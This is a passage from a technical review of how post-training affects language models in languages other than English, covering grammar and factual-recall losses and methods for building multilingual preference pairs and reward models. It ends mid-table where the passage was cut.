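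Chen and Jumelet ran 121,305 of these pairs through 23 base models and their post-trained versions. The models came from six families: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere Labs. They asked in four ways:

- The model sees each sentence alone.
- A short cue in English comes first, stating which language the sentence is in.
- The same cue comes first, but in the language of the sentence.
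- A question in English asks which of the two sentences is grammatical, and the model must answer 1 or 2.

The first three methods compare the probabilities of the two sentences, and the fourth uses the model's answer. The table gives average accuracy over all languages for the largest model in each family. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Model | Sentence alone, before | Sentence alone, after | Question, before | Question, after |
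|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 76.1 | 84.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 79.2 | 54.5 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 54.8 |

On average, accuracy on sentences alone fell by 3.5 points after post-training. Adding either cue raised the scores of both versions by about 2 points, so the drop stayed almost the same. Accuracy on the question fell by only 0.5 points, and Gemma 3 and Llama scored slightly higher on it.

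Chen and Jumelet use the term "inarticulate gap" for how much higher a post-trained model scores on sentence probabilities than on the question. They interpret it as grammatical knowledge that the model cannot express in chat. Gemma 4 has the opposite gap, as its post-trained version scores 6 points higher on the question than on sentence probabilities, where it lost the most. When asked, it can therefore still pick out many grammatical sentences that it now gives a lower probability than the ungrammatical ones. Some of its measured loss is probably a shift in probabilities rather than a loss of knowledge.

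When tested on sentences without a cue, the post-trained model did better than its base model in four of the 23 pairs, all from the Qwen families. The largest gain was 6 points, for Qwen 3 8B. But with a cue in the language of the sentence, the base model did better in all 23 pairs. The Qwen models therefore probably gained because their base versions handle sentences without context badly.

### The normalised tax

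A loss of 3 points means more for a model that starts at 60 per cent than for one that starts at 99, because guessing already gives 50. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the loss by the accuracy above chance that the base model had:

$$\text{normalised tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}-50}$$

For Hebrew in Gemma 3 27B, this share is 7.9 / (92.2 − 50), or 18.7 per cent. For English it is 3.0 / (99.2 − 50), or 6.1 per cent. In post-training, the model therefore lost about three times as large a share of its Hebrew grammar as of its English grammar.

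Among the largest models in each of the six families, the average tax ranges from 1.4 per cent for TinyAya to 30.9 per cent for Gemma 4 31B. Size does not explain the order, since TinyAya is the smallest of these models. The developers have not documented their post-training fully enough to identify the cause.

TinyAya's low figure is largely an artefact of the formula. Its base model got 18 of 34 Bhojpuri pairs right, one more than the 17 expected from guessing, and its post-trained version got 24. The tax for Bhojpuri is therefore (18 − 24) / (18 − 17), or −600 per cent. Without Bhojpuri, TinyAya's average would rise to about 8 per cent. Measured in percentage points, Qwen 3.5 lost the least overall. TinyAya lost 4.4 points in the seven languages with the most web text, more than any other model except Gemma 4. Gemma 4's high figure is more reliable, because it also lost the most in percentage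 points.

The normalised tax also tends to be higher in languages with less web text. In Gemma 3 27B it averages 7.1 per cent in the seven languages with the most and 20.6 per cent in those with the least. The second figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 12.8 to 28.1) and excludes 12 languages in which a Gemma 3 base model did no better than chance. Larger models lose less; in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the corresponding averages are 23.4 and 35.9 per cent.

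A team that uses this measure should also report the plain loss and the number of test items. It should treat any language that starts near 50 per cent as unmeasured, because a low tax there may only mean that the score had little room to fall.

### Which sentences a model loses

An average loss can include gains on some items. Gemma 4 31B got 78.2 per cent of all items right both before and after post-training, and 4.5 per cent wrong both times. Another 14.5 per cent went from right to wrong and 2.9 per cent from wrong to right, a net loss of 11.6 percentage points. This is larger than the drop in the table because languages with more items have more weight in these figures. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families, by 5 to 1 in Gemma 4 and by 1.4 to 1 in Qwen 3.5.

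The base model had only narrowly got most of the lost items right. Chen and Jumelet measure this by the margin, which is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. In Gemma 4, the median margin was 5 for items it later lost (the grammatical sentence was about 150 times as probable) and 8 for items it kept (about 3,000 times as probable).

Narrow margins are more common in low-resource languages, but they do not fully explain the greater losses there. Gemma 4 lost 8.0 per cent of the items it had got right in the seven languages with the most text, and 25.4 per cent in those with the least. When Chen and Jumelet compared items with the same margin, allowing for sentence structure and type of agreement, the odds of losing an item were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least text, depending on the family. A base model's confidence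 is therefore a poor guide to how much it will lose in a low-resource language after post-training.

Losses were also higher for rare verb forms. Gemma 4 lost 37.4 per cent of items with a dual, a form for exactly two people or things, compared with 11.7 per cent of items in the third person. It also lost 43 English items. In one, the base model gave the higher probability to "Many details remain to be worked out", while the post-trained model gave it to the version with *remains*. In this item, as in most of the 43, there is no singular noun between the subject and verb to cause the error.

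MultiBLiMP tests agreement, which is only one part of grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like the English *ever*, which fit only in certain contexts, such as after a negation. In Icelandic, six models averaged 66.7 per cent on this test and 86.4 per cent on MultiBLiMP, though the first figure comes from only 47 pairs. MultiBLiMP also doesn't include Swahili, so a team that serves Swahili speakers would need a separate test, such as the minimal pairs for noun classes that Jumelet and colleagues credit to Kryvosheieva and Levy (2025).

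### Question answering and dialects in earlier models

Results for older models were more favourable. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine 7-billion-parameter models, all derived from Llama 2 or Mistral.

| Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Not released | Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) |
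| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT | Zephyr (DPO) |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) |

The comparison covered nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, was scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. Scores improved significantly in most languages after post-training, and none got significantly worse. In TyDiQA, the model has to copy the answer to a question out of a passage, and its written answer was scored. Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four finished models did worse in Bengali than their base models, by 0.8 to 12.7 points.

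Most of the change came from instruction tuning. Ryan and colleagues attribute the improvements to the instruction-tuning data. Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but 13.1 per cent of the data was in other languages, mainly because it included shared ChatGPT conversations. Only 71 examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's instruction data was 99.9 per cent English.

This explanation fits the results, but the released models also differ in other ways. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) later varied the languages in 220 controlled instruction-tuning runs on mathematics and software commands. Adding even one other language to English improved results in English and in other languages. This supports the role of the training data, though the tasks were different.

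Post-training also widened the performance gaps between dialects of English. Ryan and colleagues had models guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player describes the word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before post-training to as much as 17.1 points after. Instruction tuning raised Mistral's score by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. DPO then produced a further significant gain on American English.

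However, the base models guessed only 5 to 8 per cent of the words, so their scores left little room for a gap. Post-training may have created the difference in understanding, or it may have taught the models to play the game and so revealed an existing difference.

### Facts after instruction tuning

Factual knowledge mostly declined. For *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote multiple-choice questions in ten languages about which region a city belongs to and when famous people were born or died. They drew the facts evenly from countries where those languages are spoken, so that the questions would not favour English. A second set of questions tested common sense. Each question followed a worked example, and the models could answer only with an option letter.

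The table shows how scores changed from the base model to the tuned one. On this scale, 0 is the accuracy expected from guessing and 100 is ChatGPT's accuracy in English in 2023.

| Tuned model (base model) | Tuning data | Facts: English | Facts: Chinese | Facts: eight others | Common sense: English | Common sense: Chinese | Common sense: eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (LLaMA) | English | −2.0 | −3.0 | +3.1 | +25.5 | +6.7 | +9.2 |
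| BayLing (LLaMA) | Includes Chinese | −13.7 | +2.1 | −9.7 | +25.2 | +22.4 | +8.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat (Llama 2) | English | −10.9 | −15.1 | −6.6 | −4.0 | −19.0 | −10.2 |
| Vicuna 1.5 (Llama 2) | Includes Chinese | −7.9 | −11.1 | −2.3 | +12.5 | +8.2 | +10.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that multilingual instruction tuning damages factual knowledge less than English-only tuning, but the evidence for a general benefit is thin. Vicuna lost less than Llama 2 Chat in every column, but Llama 2 Chat had also been through RLHF, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions' language. Among the models built on the first LLaMA, multilingual tuning helped with facts in Chinese but did much worse than English-only tuning in English and the other eight languages.

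They also tested whether a fact learned in English becomes available in another language. They trained models on invented facts in English, such as which imaginary continent a place lies on, and on the translated names. They then measured the share of facts recalled in English that the model also recalled in the other language, and subtracted 5 percentage points for guessing. In Chinese the result was close to zero before and after instruction tuning. In German, Vicuna reached only 13 per cent. Later training that restores a fact in English may therefore not restore it in Chinese.

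### Whether the results conflict

Most of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Chen and Jumelet provide the clearest evidence, because they gave the same models the same sentences in different formats. After post-training, Llama 3.1 8B did worse when scored on sentence probabilities but better when asked a question about the sentences, so a study using only one of these tests would have found only the decline or only the improvement.

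Belebele and TyDiQA supply a passage that contains the answer, so a model can improve by using the text better, without learning new facts, but Gao and colleagues' questions require it to recall a fact. Llama 2 Chat, for example, had no significant losses on Belebele, but it declined in most languages on TyDiQA and did worse at recalling facts in all three columns of the table.

However, format cannot explain every loss. In every column, Vicuna improved on common sense and declined on facts, although both tests used the same answer format. If it had only become worse at choosing a letter, both scores should have fallen. This is good evidence that post-training can weaken one ability while strengthening another.

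The studies also overlap too little to show whether newer training recipes do more harm than older ones. Only five of the nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested are in MultiBLiMP, and one of those, Bengali, has just 21 sentence pairs. The models come from different generations as well.

For a multilingual model, a team should measure at least grammar, factual recall and written answers in each language, because a gain in one does not make up for a loss in another. After post-training, a model may summarise documents better in Bengali but recall dates less accurately.

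### Stages and chat templates

Comparing a base model with its finished version does not show which stage of post-training caused a change. Gemma 3's loss of 7.9 points in Hebrew could be a single drop, or a 12-point drop during instruction tuning followed by a recovery of about 4 points during preference optimisation. Ryan and colleagues could separate the stages for three of their four finished models, but they could not change one factor at a time, which requires experiments that isolate the preference stage.

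Chat templates are a second difficulty. A template is the set of markers around each turn in a conversation, and these markers change the probabilities of the text that follows. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text and post-trained models inside their templates, so the tax they measured combines the effects of training and format.

The format is probably not the whole explanation. In their earlier study of 42 models, Jumelet and colleagues found that post-training lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average, after allowing for model size and family. Gemma 3 27B fell from 90.2 to 85.8 per cent, and using different templates did not improve the results of the post-trained Gemma 3 models. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another measure. For two Qwen2.5 models, the template greatly increased the size of probability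 margins but did not change the direction of the difference between the base and tuned versions.

Researchers have not settled on one prompt format for comparing base and tuned models. *LLM DNA* (2025), a study of how to detect which models are related, recommends leaving out the chat template so that base and chat models receive the same input. This may put the tuned model at a disadvantage, because it was trained with the template. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) instead gives base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question, inside the template where one exists, so the task changes along with the model.

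Written answers have the same problem. When Ryan and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on the guessing game, it seemed to do worse than its base model. It was explaining each guess first, and the 10-token limit cut it off before it reached the word. With its chat template and a 100-token limit, it did better than the base model.

A team with its own checkpoints can reduce these problems by scoring each checkpoint in every language, with and without the template, and keeping the result for each item. A loss that appears in both formats is much more likely to be real. The team can then use the item results to check whether a later stage brought back the sentences and facts the model had lost, or raised the average by getting different ones right.

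## Building preference pairs in languages other than English

After measuring its starting model, a team needs preference pairs in the languages it serves. Few ready-made pairs exist outside English, so teams translate English pairs, pay native speakers to rank replies or generate pairs with language models. These methods vary in cost and in how the chosen replies differ from the rejected ones, and a model trained with DPO learns those differences.

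### Translating English pairs

The cheapest method is to machine-translate an English dataset and keep the original rankings. Its typical fault is that the rankings were made for the English text and may not hold for the translation. A translation system may smooth over the clumsy wording that made one reply worse, or garble the better reply.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for training reward models. They translated 86,000 English pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained one reward model on each version, and tested how often each model picked the better reply in the four languages. The table shows the results for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B.

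| Test language | Trained on translated pairs (%) | Trained on English pairs (%) | Difference in chat (points) | Difference in reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | −14.0 | +26.7 |

Training on the English originals gave the better reward model on average in every language, and a second base model showed the same pattern. The exception was Chinese chat, where the English-trained model was right only 54.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Its average for Chinese was still higher because of its large lead in reasoning. Hong and colleagues think English training works well because it disturbs the base model's internal representations least. Translation errors could also explain the gap, and the experiment can't separate the two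 explanations.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, found that translation caused a smaller loss in quality for summaries. They used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and compared the picks with the unaided model's summaries. Across 30 combinations of languages, the picks had an average win rate of 58.8 per cent when the reward models were trained on the original ratings, and 57.5 per cent when they were trained on translated data. Neither comparison included pairs written by native speakers, so how much quality translation loses in full remains unknown.

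### Native speakers and corrected translations

Native speakers can rank replies to prompts in their own language, which avoids translation. However, this is expensive, and raters are in short supply. OpenAssistant contains human-rated chats in many languages, but Wu and colleagues could use only the English, Spanish and Russian parts because the others were too small. Human rankings are also noisy. In the summary dataset that Wu and colleagues used, two people judging the same Spanish summary agreed 67 per cent of the time.

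The shortage is acute in Irish. About 72,000 people speak it daily outside education, although nearly 1.9 million say they can speak it. *Qomhrá* (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a proficient learner could stand in for a native speaker. A learner and a native speaker each made 120 judgements comparing Irish text from six commercial models. Both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but the learner ranked GPT-5-mini second and Claude Sonnet 4 last, while the native speaker reversed those two. With one person in each role, the difference may partly be individual taste, but it is still a reason to check learners' rankings against a native speaker's before relying on them.

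Corrected machine translations are a cheaper source of human judgement. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) built preference pairs from existing datasets in which people had corrected machine translations from English. In each pair, the prompt is a request for a translation, the chosen reply is the corrected text, and the rejected reply is the raw machine output. This gave 100 training pairs in each of eight languages without new annotation.

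However, these pairs cover only one task, and the two replies may barely differ. In one of the two sample pairs that Pokharel and colleagues print, the chosen and rejected replies are the same German sentence. The model learns nothing from such a pair under DPO because the two terms in the loss cancel. Pal and colleagues linked pairs that differ by a word or two to falling probabilities for chosen replies.

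### Asking a strong model for a good and a bad reply

McInerney and colleagues avoided most of the human work by having a strong model write both replies. They took English prompts and replies from LIMA, a small, carefully selected instruction dataset, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate each prompt into Irish and produce two Irish versions of the reply. The first had to be natural, direct and fluent, and the second unhelpful, inaccurate, awkward and unidiomatic, with a very high contrast between the two. This produced 1,000 pairs at the cost of the model calls.

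To check the labels, they showed pairs of replies to the native speaker, with the two replies in random order, and asked which was better. Agreement with the intended labels was 0.978 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two options, that is about 99 matches in 100 pairs.

Such high agreement mainly shows that the bad replies were obviously bad. The model to be trained might never produce such deliberately awkward Irish, and learning to avoid it may do little to correct the model's real mistakes. The bad replies also combine several faults, so under DPO the model could learn to make them less likely by detecting only the easiest fault, such as odd word order, and learn nothing about accuracy. McInerney and colleagues built the pairs for later use and did not train a model on them, so the method's effect on a finished model is untested. For OLMo 3, Ettinger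 and colleagues use a small model's ordinary replies as the contrast, which at least contain errors that models really make.

### Sampling the model's own replies

The fourth method is to sample several replies from the model being trained and score them with a reward model. Teams commonly draw about five replies per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that going from 5 to 200 samples did not steadily improve the trained model and often made it worse, even though more samples should yield a better chosen reply.

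They traced the problem to the rejected reply. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 200 scores and marked seven points: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then ran DPO on all 21 pairs of these points with each of four models. DPO worked best when the chosen reply came from the top of the range (the maximum or μ + 2σ) and the rejected reply was the one nearest to μ − 2σ rather than the minimum.

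An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose a model writes 20 replies to *Kwa nini maji ya bahari yana chumvi?* ("Why is sea water salty?") and they receive these scores:

| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the target score for the rejected reply is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. The rule therefore pairs the reply that scored 9 with the one that scored 2. The older method would have rejected the reply that scored 0, which teaches the model only to avoid gibberish if that reply is a single syllable repeated to the end. Rejecting the reply that scored 2 teaches the model something about the content of the answer if that reply is a fluent sentence that wrongly attributes the salt to fish.

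For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing replies at μ + 2σ with replies at μ − 2σ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points higher than the older method. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6 per cent, because the two replies were too alike. Pairing the maximum with the minimum gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

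When there are too few samples to estimate the distribution, they suggest using the lowest-scoring of five random replies as the rejected one. This is milder than μ − 2σ because, if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. In the example, if the five replies scored 8, 7, 7, 6 and 5, the one that scored 5 would be rejected. This method still worked, and results improved up to a point as they drew more candidates for the chosen reply.

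All of these experiments were in English. Zhang and colleagues, who applied the rule across seven languages, generated 64 replies to each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million replies per language. This requires considerable computation but no human annotation. The chosen reply can also be no better than the best one the model already writes, so a model with poor Swahili will learn to prefer the least poor of its replies.

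### Whether English-trained reward models can rank other languages

Sampling works only if the reward model can rank replies in the language concerned, and most reward models are trained on English preferences. Wu and colleagues tested whether this ability carries over between languages by training reward models on human ratings in one language and using them to improve output in another, either through reinforcement learning or by picking the best of several samples. In the most successful cases, people preferred the result to the original model's output more than 70 per cent of the time. English was usually among the best languages for training the reward model.

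A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may overrate certain Spanish words, which a model writing in Spanish can learn to overuse. An English reward model is less likely to have this bias. Their evidence for this explanation is weak, but the result itself held up with both human and automatic judges.

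Hong and colleagues extended the test to DPO. They translated 10,000 English prompts, sampled four replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. When they scored replies with the English-trained reward model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English-trained reward model was more useful than the one trained on translated pairs in three of the four languages, and tied with it in Chinese, where it had ranked chat replies badly.

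These languages all have plenty of text. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 reward models in 23 languages, using a machine-translated English benchmark with the translations checked by people and faulty items removed. General chat models asked to choose the better reply scored 3 per cent lower on average than in English. The drop was more than 8 per cent for models trained specifically to output a score and for DPO models used through their implicit reward. The table shows the percentage of pairs that four of the tested models ranked correctly.

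| Reward model | Spanish | Chinese | Greek | Persian | Hebrew | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (asked to choose) | 84.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (outputs a score) | 79.8 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 72.9 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B (outputs a score) | 75.4 | 72.0 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 70.3 | 60.9 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO (implicit reward) | 72.1 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 59.4 |

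The worst results are in languages with their own scripts or, for Persian, a modified Arabic one. Chinese holds up well in all four models, so a non-Latin script alone is not enough to cause failure. The more likely cause is that a model was trained on too little text in a particular script, which would explain why URM fails in Hebrew and BTRM in Greek and Hindi. Chat scores fell most, with URM scoring 20.8 points lower than in English.

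Newer reward models, including the one that Zhang and colleagues used, do better on average, but their rankings can still be close to random in a particular language. M-RewardBench does not include Swahili. A few hundred Swahili pairs ranked by native speakers would be enough to check whether a reward model is usable in Swahili before it labels a whole dataset.

Even a reward model that ranks replies well within each language may score languages on different scales. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight scoring models the same prompts and replies in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to score highest, and English, Italian and French ones lowest. In one case, a reward model preferred the right reply in both English and Ukrainian, but scored the wrong one −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. With a single cut-off score, the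 share of replies accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

The selection rule avoids this problem because it calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each prompt in each language. Many teams also discard prompts whose best reply scores below a fixed threshold. Using the same threshold for all languages would make this filter strict on English and lenient on Hindi.

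The language of the reply can also affect a reward model's score, even when the prompt stays the same. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper on cultural knowledge, kept each prompt in one language, translated the reply into ten, and found that two of the reward models tested favoured English replies. If a model sometimes answers Swahili prompts in English, such a reward model could select the English reply as the chosen one. A team should therefore remove replies in the wrong language before scoring, unless it is deliberately building pairs that contrast reply languages.

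### Using the gap between languages as the signal

Two methods from one research group need no separate reward model. The first, from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, assumes that a model's English replies are better than its replies in other languages, and that this remains true after translation. The model answers the same prompt in both languages and translates its own answers. With German as the other language, the pairs are:

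| Prompt | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| German | The model's English answer, translated into German | The model's own German answer |
| English | The model's own English answer | The model's German answer, translated into English |

Training uses the DPO loss plus a likelihood term for the chosen reply. The improved model then writes new pairs for a second round.

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption that a model's English answers, once translated, are better than those it writes directly in another language. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 0 to 10. The model's own German answers averaged 4.69, while its English answers translated into German averaged 8.96. In head-to-head comparisons, the preference labels were more reliable in languages where the model was weaker. GPT-4 preferred the reply labelled as better in 57 per cent of Spanish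 pairs, 70 per cent of German pairs and 79 per cent of Japanese pairs.

Training used 1,000 prompts in each of five languages. After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 14.72 to 22.18 per cent. The English win rate also rose, from 24.9 to 34.1 per cent, so learning to avoid the translated replies helped too. Most of the gain outside English came in the first round. Spanish and German slipped slightly in the second, probably because the gap that supplied the training signal had narrowed. In a separate test on mathematics, the method raised accuracy on MGSM, a set of school problems in several languages, by 13.9 points.

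Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer in the right language, not from better answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct often replied in the wrong language, which helps explain why its own Russian answers averaged only 2.21. The chosen replies were in Russian, so the method also trained the model to answer in Russian. In the first round, the Russian win rate rose from 7.8 to 18.0, while the Spanish win rate, which started much higher, rose only from 18.1 to 21.8. The signal also depends on the model translating well, which is hard in Swahili.

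The second method avoids translating replies. In Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, the scorer is a model that has already been through DPO in English. As the DPO formula implies, the change in a reply's probability during that training serves as a reward. The method works in four steps:

1. The model writes ten replies to a prompt in the target language, for example German.
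2. For scoring, the English version of the prompt replaces the German one, with an added instruction to answer only in German.
3. The score is the implicit reward minus a penalty for length.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a pair with the original German prompt.

Written out, the score for reply y is

$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\,|\,x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\,|\,x_{\mathrm{en}})}-\alpha|y|$$

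where x_en is the English prompt with its added instruction, |y| is the length of the reply, and the reference is the model before English DPO. Suppose that β is 0.1 and two German replies are equally long. English DPO raised the log-probability of the first from −80 to −74 and lowered that of the second from −60 to −61. Before the length penalty, they score 0.6 and −0.1. The first reply wins although it is still the less likely of the two, because the score measures only what the preference training changed.

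Scoring with the English prompt mattered. Yang and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o agreed with each scoring method's ranking on 100 pairs per language. The last row is a conventional reward model trained on conversations that people had rated in several languages.

| What the scorer reads | Spanish (%) | Russian (%) | German (%) | French (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original reply | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
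| Translated prompt, original reply | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| English prompt, reply translated into English | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Conventional multilingual reward model | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

With 100 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. Differences within one language are therefore uncertain, but the order of the first three rows is the same in all four languages. Translating the prompt into the reply's language removed most of the signal, and translating the reply into English removed all of it. Training on rankings of translated replies made the model worse in every language except English.

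Two rounds of training with the English prompt raised the average win rate by 12.72 points, from 13.71 to 26.43 per cent. After adjustment for length, the gain shrinks to 5.97 points, because replies became about a third longer despite the penalty. In the same set-up, the first method reached 17.00 per cent, or 13.91 after the adjustment. A separate run in lower-resource languages produced uneven gains. Without adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 4.4 to 14.1 per cent in Bengali and from 14.2 to 29.6 in Thai, but only from 3.4 to 6.3 in Swahili. English preferences can therefore help to rank Swahili replies, but the model must still be able to write good replies in Swahili.

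### Reweighting uncertain pairs

All of these methods produce some wrong labels. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label, which is where mislabelled pairs tend to end up. Pokharel and colleagues designed CAPO (Confidence-Aware Preference Optimization) to depend less on doubtful pairs. It drops the reference model and adds a ratio to the usual difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\big[\log\pi(y^+|x)-\log\pi(y^-|x)\big]+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+|x)}{\log\pi(y^-|x)}\right)$$

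They chose a ratio partly because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. They argue that the reward difference for a similar pair is larger in English than in Nepali, for example, and that DPO therefore favours languages that need fewer tokens. The ratio is supposed to be larger when the preference is clearer.

The printed formula does the reverse, because log-probabilities are negative and the ratio therefore gets smaller as the chosen reply becomes more likely. If the chosen reply has a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −60, the ratio is 0.83; if the values are swapped, it is 1.2. With the published settings, α = 2 and β = 0.1, adding the ratio cuts the weight on the correctly ranked pair from 0.27 to 0.07 and the weight on the wrongly ranked pair from 0.73 to 0.20. Both weights shrink by roughly a factor of four, so their relative size barely changes.

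Lower weights may still help when data is noisy, since they limit how far any pair can move the model. But the ratio also reduces the loss before the model has learned anything. Two equally likely replies give a loss of 0.127 instead of the 0.693 they would give without the ratio, so CAPO's lower training loss is not evidence of better learning.

After training on 800 corrected translations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 7.40 out of 10 on a chat test in seven languages, compared with 7.09 after DPO and 7.03 before either kind of training. Its German score fell from 7.43 to 7.07. The test had only 80 prompts per language, and the experiment did not show whether the ratio's reweighting caused the gain. Checking a sample of the pairs by hand is probably a better first response to noisy labels than changing the loss.

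### Style and cultural content

Text translated from English often keeps traces of it. In one example from Pokharel and colleagues, the machine translation of a sentence about a traitor contains the phrase *Feigling und Turncoat*, with the second noun left in English. A human corrected the phrase to *Feigling und Verräter*. Other traces are subtler, such as English word order or idioms that a native speaker would not use.

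How much translated style a model learns from preference pairs depends on which replies are translations. If both are, they share much of the same style, and it largely cancels in the DPO loss. Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding is riskier because, for prompts outside English, the chosen reply is a translation and the rejected one is not. With German prompts, for example, the model also learns to prefer whatever consistently distinguishes translated German from original German, and the added likelihood term trains it to imitate the translation as well. This follows from how the pairs are built; the reported win rates do not measure it.

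Machine-translated data may have harmed an Irish model during instruction tuning. McInerney and colleagues trained the model on instructions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated from English. Its scores for translating between Irish and English then fell from about 22 in both directions to 11.7 in one and 7.7 in the other on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. They attribute the drop to the machine-translated data, but they had no matching set of native Irish instructions for comparison, so the tuning itself could be responsible.

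Cultural content is harder to repair, because even a perfect translation of an English prompt is still an English speaker's question. A translated dataset may have plenty about American tax returns and nothing about paying school fees by mobile phone in Kenya. Sampling fresh replies does not solve this if the prompts come from English, as they did in nearly all of these experiments. Benchmarks can also miss the problem. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts with concepts specific to English, which made their test fairer but means it measures little local knowledge. Wu and colleagues expect English-trained reward models to work less well on culture-specific tasks, where a good answer in one language may not be good in another.

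English can still be a useful source for local facts. The instruction-tuned Irish model answered 79 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions about Ireland correctly in English and 68 per cent in Irish, so translating its English answers might improve its Irish ones. Translation cannot supply the questions, so a team with only a few days of a native speaker's time may get more from having them write prompts and check a sample of rankings than correct translated replies.

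## Choosing which languages to train on

A team that can afford 50,000 preference pairs could use them all for English, give 10,000 to each of five languages, or spread them over 23 languages at about 2,200 each. English pairs are the cheapest and usually the cleanest, but users of other languages then depend on cross-lingual transfer. A wider mixture covers more languages directly but leaves less data for each. Training on one language can also make the model worse in another, an effect called interference.

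### The 23-language experiment

Dang and colleagues compared these three splits in 2024. They started with the instruction-tuned Aya 23 8B, which covers 23 languages. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two replies to each. Cohere's Command model wrote one reply in English, which they machine-translated, and Command R+ wrote the other directly in each language. A reward model picked the better reply.

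The five-language mixture contained English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. A larger set, with 10,000 pairs in each of the 23 languages, tested the effect of more data. Models were trained on every set with both DPO and the online method RLOO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original on 200 prompts per language, with ties allowed. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, followed by the percentage it lost.

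| Training data | Method | All 23 languages | English | Languages not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
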